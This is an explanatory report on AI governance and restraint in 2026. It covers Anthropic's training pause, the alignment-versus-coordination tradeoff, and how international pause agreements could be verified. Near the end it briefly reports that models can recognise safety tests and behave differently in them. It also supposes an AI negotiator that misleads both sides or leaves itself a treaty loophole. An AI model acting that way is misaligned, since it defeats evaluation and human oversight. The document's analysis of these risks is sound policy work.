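Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of voluntary restraint because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought moving so many researchers to safety work was also a significant sacrifice. Anthropic had already accepted a commercial loss when it refused the Pentagon's terms and gave up government business.

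The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods while the training run is on hold.

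As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The measure seems smaller than the training delay but could have a larger effect, because it applies to every new model, while the training delay happens only once.

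Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require at first. With the longer wait, the group's estimates rise to about two months and to between three and a half and five months. Anthropic seems willing to wait roughly two weeks on its own, but it wants its competitors bound as well if the wait is 60 days or more.

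In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argues that the shorter wait is absurdly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and proposing to slow to 50, when the driver should stop. After the second essay, he thought the proposed speed was closer to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a catastrophe, in which case waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total.

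These estimates measure only the delay, not its effect on safety. A short delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to fix an important weakness before training a more capable model. The people it moved to alignment may also do useful work long after January. But if the danger comes mainly from the industry's overall speed, a few days will make little difference.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The company had gone ahead with the stock market listing that Karpf thought a truly worried chief executive would have delayed. The rise suggests that a company can slow down a little without investors punishing it, but they may have been relaxed because they expected little to change.

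### Two readings of the same year

On a hopeful reading, the events of 2026 show that companies in a race can still make choices. OpenAI halted valuable training twice, and Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for an incident. Two months after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. The race to the top may be slow, but each company that adopts a practice makes it harder for the others to claim it is impossible.

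A sceptic would say the companies made only sacrifices that did little harm to their competitive position. Their pauses and delays lasted from about 11 days to at least six weeks, and other research continued. Their written policies let them relax their commitments when rivals get close or behave badly, and their joint agreement does not mention speed. Gan's model implies that even a much larger sacrifice by one company would bring only about a quarter of the benefit of binding all three.

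Both readings fit the facts so far, because a company can be free to slow down and still make little difference by doing so. The readings differ on whether rivals will follow. If rivals do, Anthropic's six weeks could matter far more than the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests, since the estimate does not count any change in how rivals behave.

Anthropic's promise, OpenAI's own security incidents and the White House Accord all came before OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Any of them could have been the reason, so this case can't show whether competition led OpenAI to adopt the practice. A better test would be a company that adopted a costly practice after losing recruits or customers to a rival that already had it, and that had suffered no serious incident and was under no government pressure. Amodei's account of his conversations with recruits implies that such cases exist, and the companies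 that lost those recruits could confirm it.

What Google and OpenAI do in the weeks before Anthropic resumes training will provide more evidence. If they delay comparable training runs, that would support the hopeful reading, especially if they cite Anthropic's example. If they bring their own runs forward to take advantage of Anthropic's delay, the delay may even have made the race worse.

Anthropic's behaviour would be more informative if it were behind its rivals. Karpf described it in September as the company winning the race, and under its own policy, a leader is expected to use its advantage for safety. If it delayed for as long after a rival had overtaken it, that would show its restraint does not depend on being ahead. Its response would also be informative if the model's alignment or security still fell short in January. Amodei promised "at least" six weeks, so Anthropic has room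 to wait longer.

OpenAI's rewritten framework will provide evidence that is easier to check. The company could keep the clause that lets it respond to a careless rival, remove it, or loosen its conditions. It could also replace its rule about halting development at the Critical level with one that is easier to satisfy. The existing rule had never applied to any OpenAI model before Astra. If the company keeps the clause as written and ever uses it, it will have to announce that publicly.

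## Should alignment or coordination come first?

AI systems may not do what people want, and even if they do, developers and states may still race each other. If both problems are real, people still have to choose which to work on or fund. That choice depends partly on whether a good outcome requires solving both problems or only one.

Let *a* be the probability that researchers solve alignment in time, and *c* the probability that developers and states coordinate in time. Assume for simplicity that the two are independent. If a good outcome needs both, its probability is *ac*. If either is enough, its probability is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the results are:

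| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good outcome | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Gain from adding 0.1 to *a* | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Gain from adding 0.1 to *c* | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If a good outcome needs both alignment and coordination, it is better to work on the one less likely to succeed, but if either alone is enough, it is better to work on the one more likely to succeed. Someone unsure which is true should choose alignment if they think that either alone is probably enough and that alignment is more likely to succeed than coordination.

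An increase in *a* is worth *c* times its size when both are needed, so alignment work is nearly worthless if *c* is close to zero. When either is enough, a low *c* makes alignment work more valuable, because nothing else is likely to help. (Alignment work would also be pointless if coordination were enough by itself and almost certain to happen, but nobody in this debate expects that.)

The table assumes that equal steps take equal effort. Even when both are needed, alignment is the better choice if the same money would raise *a* by more than five times as much as it would raise *c*. The table also assumes that work on one problem does not affect the other. If better alignment methods led developers to stop waiting, raising *a* to 0.6 would do net harm once *c* fell below about 0.083.

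### One more researcher

Rohin Shah weighed alignment against coordination in 2021, after reading Critch's Production Web story and a similar story that presents the disaster as a failure of intent alignment. He thought that greatly reducing either alignment failures or coordination failures would make both stories implausible. His best guess was that an extra technical researcher would do more good on intent alignment, other things being equal, but he thought it mattered more which topic the researcher found interesting.

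Shah's guess was about technical researchers, and it does not carry over to people with other skills. Suppose a machine learning researcher can raise *a* by ten times as much as *c*, and a diplomat can raise *c* by ten times as much as *a*. With the numbers in the table, each does the most good by working in their own speciality, whichever column is right. Whether alignment or coordination should come first can therefore depend on who is doing the work.

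Technical researchers can also work on coordination, since some of the tools *Pacing the Frontier* called for are technical. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger says far more technical work should support governance. He adds that AI ethics researchers have relevant expertise, which hardly anyone in AI safety understands.

### Restraint as part of the task

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defines failure in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* as losing control of AI. People can avoid failure by never building superintelligent agents, even if they give up most of the benefits. They solve the problem if they build such agents, keep control and can safely use their main abilities.

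Under strong competition, even solving alignment may not be enough, because a careless rival's system could already be out of control by the time one developer succeeds. But the careful developer would then have safe, extremely capable AI to help with the remaining problems, including governance.

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. A heat lamp that safely melts the slime represents progress in safety, a flashlight that shows where the slime is represents the evaluation of risk, and the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear represents the restraint of AI capabilities. Progress in safety is little use if developers move ahead without waiting for it, but restraint alone does not remove the dangers.

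Carlsmith considers political will the main bottleneck to restraint and thinks it could change quickly. An Associated Press-NORC poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. However, International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei puts the chances of a global pause at "very low", though he thinks "we should try".

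In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within one country than between countries. A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model without revealing those methods to competitors. An international body would have staff from rival states, and each state would expect the others to steal what its own developers disclosed. Any leak would also help secret projects catch up. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree to stop than to agree on when somebody may start again.

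Carlsmith also worries that restraint could concentrate AI in a single project or government, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. He supports preparing to slow down but would not accept every version of a pause. He also disagrees that safety researchers should give up nearly all technical work to campaign for restraint. He thinks an international pause might last a few years, and he wants researchers and the AI systems that help them to spend that time on alignment.

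### Stopping first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent years on technical alignment research. In 2024 it made policy and communications its top focus. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until people can align it, and thinks this could take several generations of researchers.

MIRI gives two main reasons for not relying on faster research. Many alignment problems may appear only once a system is powerful enough to take over, so researchers would have to get the solution right the first time. A well-funded crash programme might also choose the wrong solution, because few experts could recognise a good one and many people would have reasons to oversell their own. If Christiano is right that researchers will learn a great deal from nearly dangerous systems, money and time spent on alignment will achieve much more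 than MIRI expects.

MIRI thinks *a* is very low for the next decade but that a halt would be enough to prevent extinction in the meantime. On those assumptions, coordination is almost the only thing worth improving. As a first step, MIRI proposes an "off switch", in which governments would track AI hardware, confine advanced work to a few monitored places and agree on how to shut it down.

Krueger makes a related proposal for a different reason. He thinks people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time and should start preparing now. He points out that the world hasn't solved climate change even though scientists have agreed about it for roughly 40 years, and that scientists don't yet agree about AI safety. Preparation could include keeping critical infrastructure from depending on AI, which MIRI also suggests. If infrastructure did depend on AI, even a government that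 wanted to use the off switch might find doing so too disruptive.

Großmann warns that a solution to alignment may never come, and that waiting for one could delay measures society already needs. Part of his case rests on a computer science result that no procedure can decide in every case whether a sufficiently general AI system will behave as specified on every possible input. This is a worst-case result, so it does not prevent researchers from checking particular systems or narrower properties.

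The warning applies most directly to anyone who would finish alignment before dealing with institutions. It applies less to MIRI, whose proposed halt is itself an institutional measure. The halt could become permanent if MIRI required a complete guarantee before lifting it, but MIRI describes its condition as a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. That is demanding, though it does not require a proof. Carlsmith objects to very high fixed standards because other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, continue during a pause.

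### Agreements that rivals can check

Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, because China might continue. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the "assurance dilemma", in which neither side knows whether the other will keep an agreement, even when it would benefit both. Verification lets rivals agree to limits that each would be tempted to break in secret.

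*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can move faster. If it started cheating after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.

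In Gan's main example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and racing is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds but only 1 if the other side detects it in time and starts racing too. If *q* is the probability of timely detection, a country has no reason to cheat when

*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 32%. Neither country would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, since that is all it gains from the pause. As the time available for detection shrinks, keeping *q* at 32% costs more, and after 18.9 months it costs too much.

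The next table shows how many months the pause could last with cheaper or more expensive monitoring, and with a delay before a country can restart its programme.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never possible | Never possible | Never possible |

The payoffs are invented, and the countries might race even when a pause is possible. More equal rivals would also find it harder to pause, because a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper monitoring or other terms that make cheating less attractive.

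One such term requires both countries to do the same amount of verified safety research, which extends the pause in the main example to 25.5 months. Alignment and coordination can also help each other in another way. If making the next generation of AI safe took 24 months of research, a pause of 18.9 months would be too short. Researchers could close the gap by working about 27% faster, or engineers could by halving the cost of monitoring.

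Some monitoring could begin now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable, although inspectors cannot watch continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include verification mechanisms built into chips.

An inspector who stands next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that records a data centre's network traffic so that both sides can check it later. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that could let one country run agreed software on its secret data and prove the result was genuine without revealing the data. This could let rivals accept checks they would otherwise refuse as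 spying.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that serious effort could make rules for AI in data centres verifiable within a few years. Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would draw level in

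8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months,

and one with a hundredth would take about 53 months. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, or faster if AI automated the research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and others may prove undesirable. Carlsmith fears that the surveillance needed to rule out every secret project would itself be dangerous.

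Negotiators might write an AI treaty that limits data centres but not research on algorithms. War on the Rocks notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty similarly excluded underground tests, the ones that required intrusive verification. With research left unrestricted, however, secret projects would gradually weaken the AI treaty.

Governments have only begun to discuss these questions. At their May 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Beijing formally announced the talks, but Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Researchers from both countries are further along. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each side could check.

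Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that a developer's own reports do not replace external verification. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### Measuring dangerous capabilities

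A limit on compute is relatively easy to check, but compute is only roughly related to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still uses one as a stand-in, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on evidence that a system is safe.

Good tests of dangerous capabilities would let rivals agree that anyone whose model can do a specified dangerous thing must stop until it has suitable safeguards. Rivals could sign this even if they disagreed about how soon such a model would arrive. A government that expected none for 20 years would expect to give up nothing until then, while a more worried government would be protected if one came sooner. OpenAI already slowed its own work when Astra approached its Critical threshold, and a shared test could extend such a threshold to its competitors.

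Each side would also need proof that the other had tested the right model and reported the true result. Even a true result can mislead, because models can recognise tests. In an experiment that Großmann cites, models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often in safety tests.

Companies can agree on a test and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that the two companies agree on measuring but not on the limit. Their disagreement has still narrowed, since they can now argue about a number on a shared scale.

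### Cooperative AI

*Cooperative AI* is research on how AI systems acting for different people or organizations can find, make and keep agreements. It could let rivals agree on rules for situations that move too fast for people to negotiate each one, such as how their agents share computing power or respond to a suspected cyberattack.

This work is at an earlier stage than inspection. Großmann describes a 2026 proposal by Truong and colleagues to test whether rules, monitoring and penalties stop AI agents from overusing shared compute or memory. He also cites a study by Bajaj and colleagues, which found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter a group's decision, even with identical models and instructions. Rivals might therefore have to agree on the procedure before they could trust their agents' decisions.

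Carlsmith thinks AI could help with monitoring and negotiation, but not as much as with alignment research, because restraint depends on political choices that people have to make. The AI would have to be safe enough to trust with the work. A system that pursued its own goals could mislead both sides or leave itself a loophole in the treaty. Governments can send inspectors into data centres before anyone solves alignment, but they would need considerable progress on alignment before letting AI negotiate or enforce the rules.
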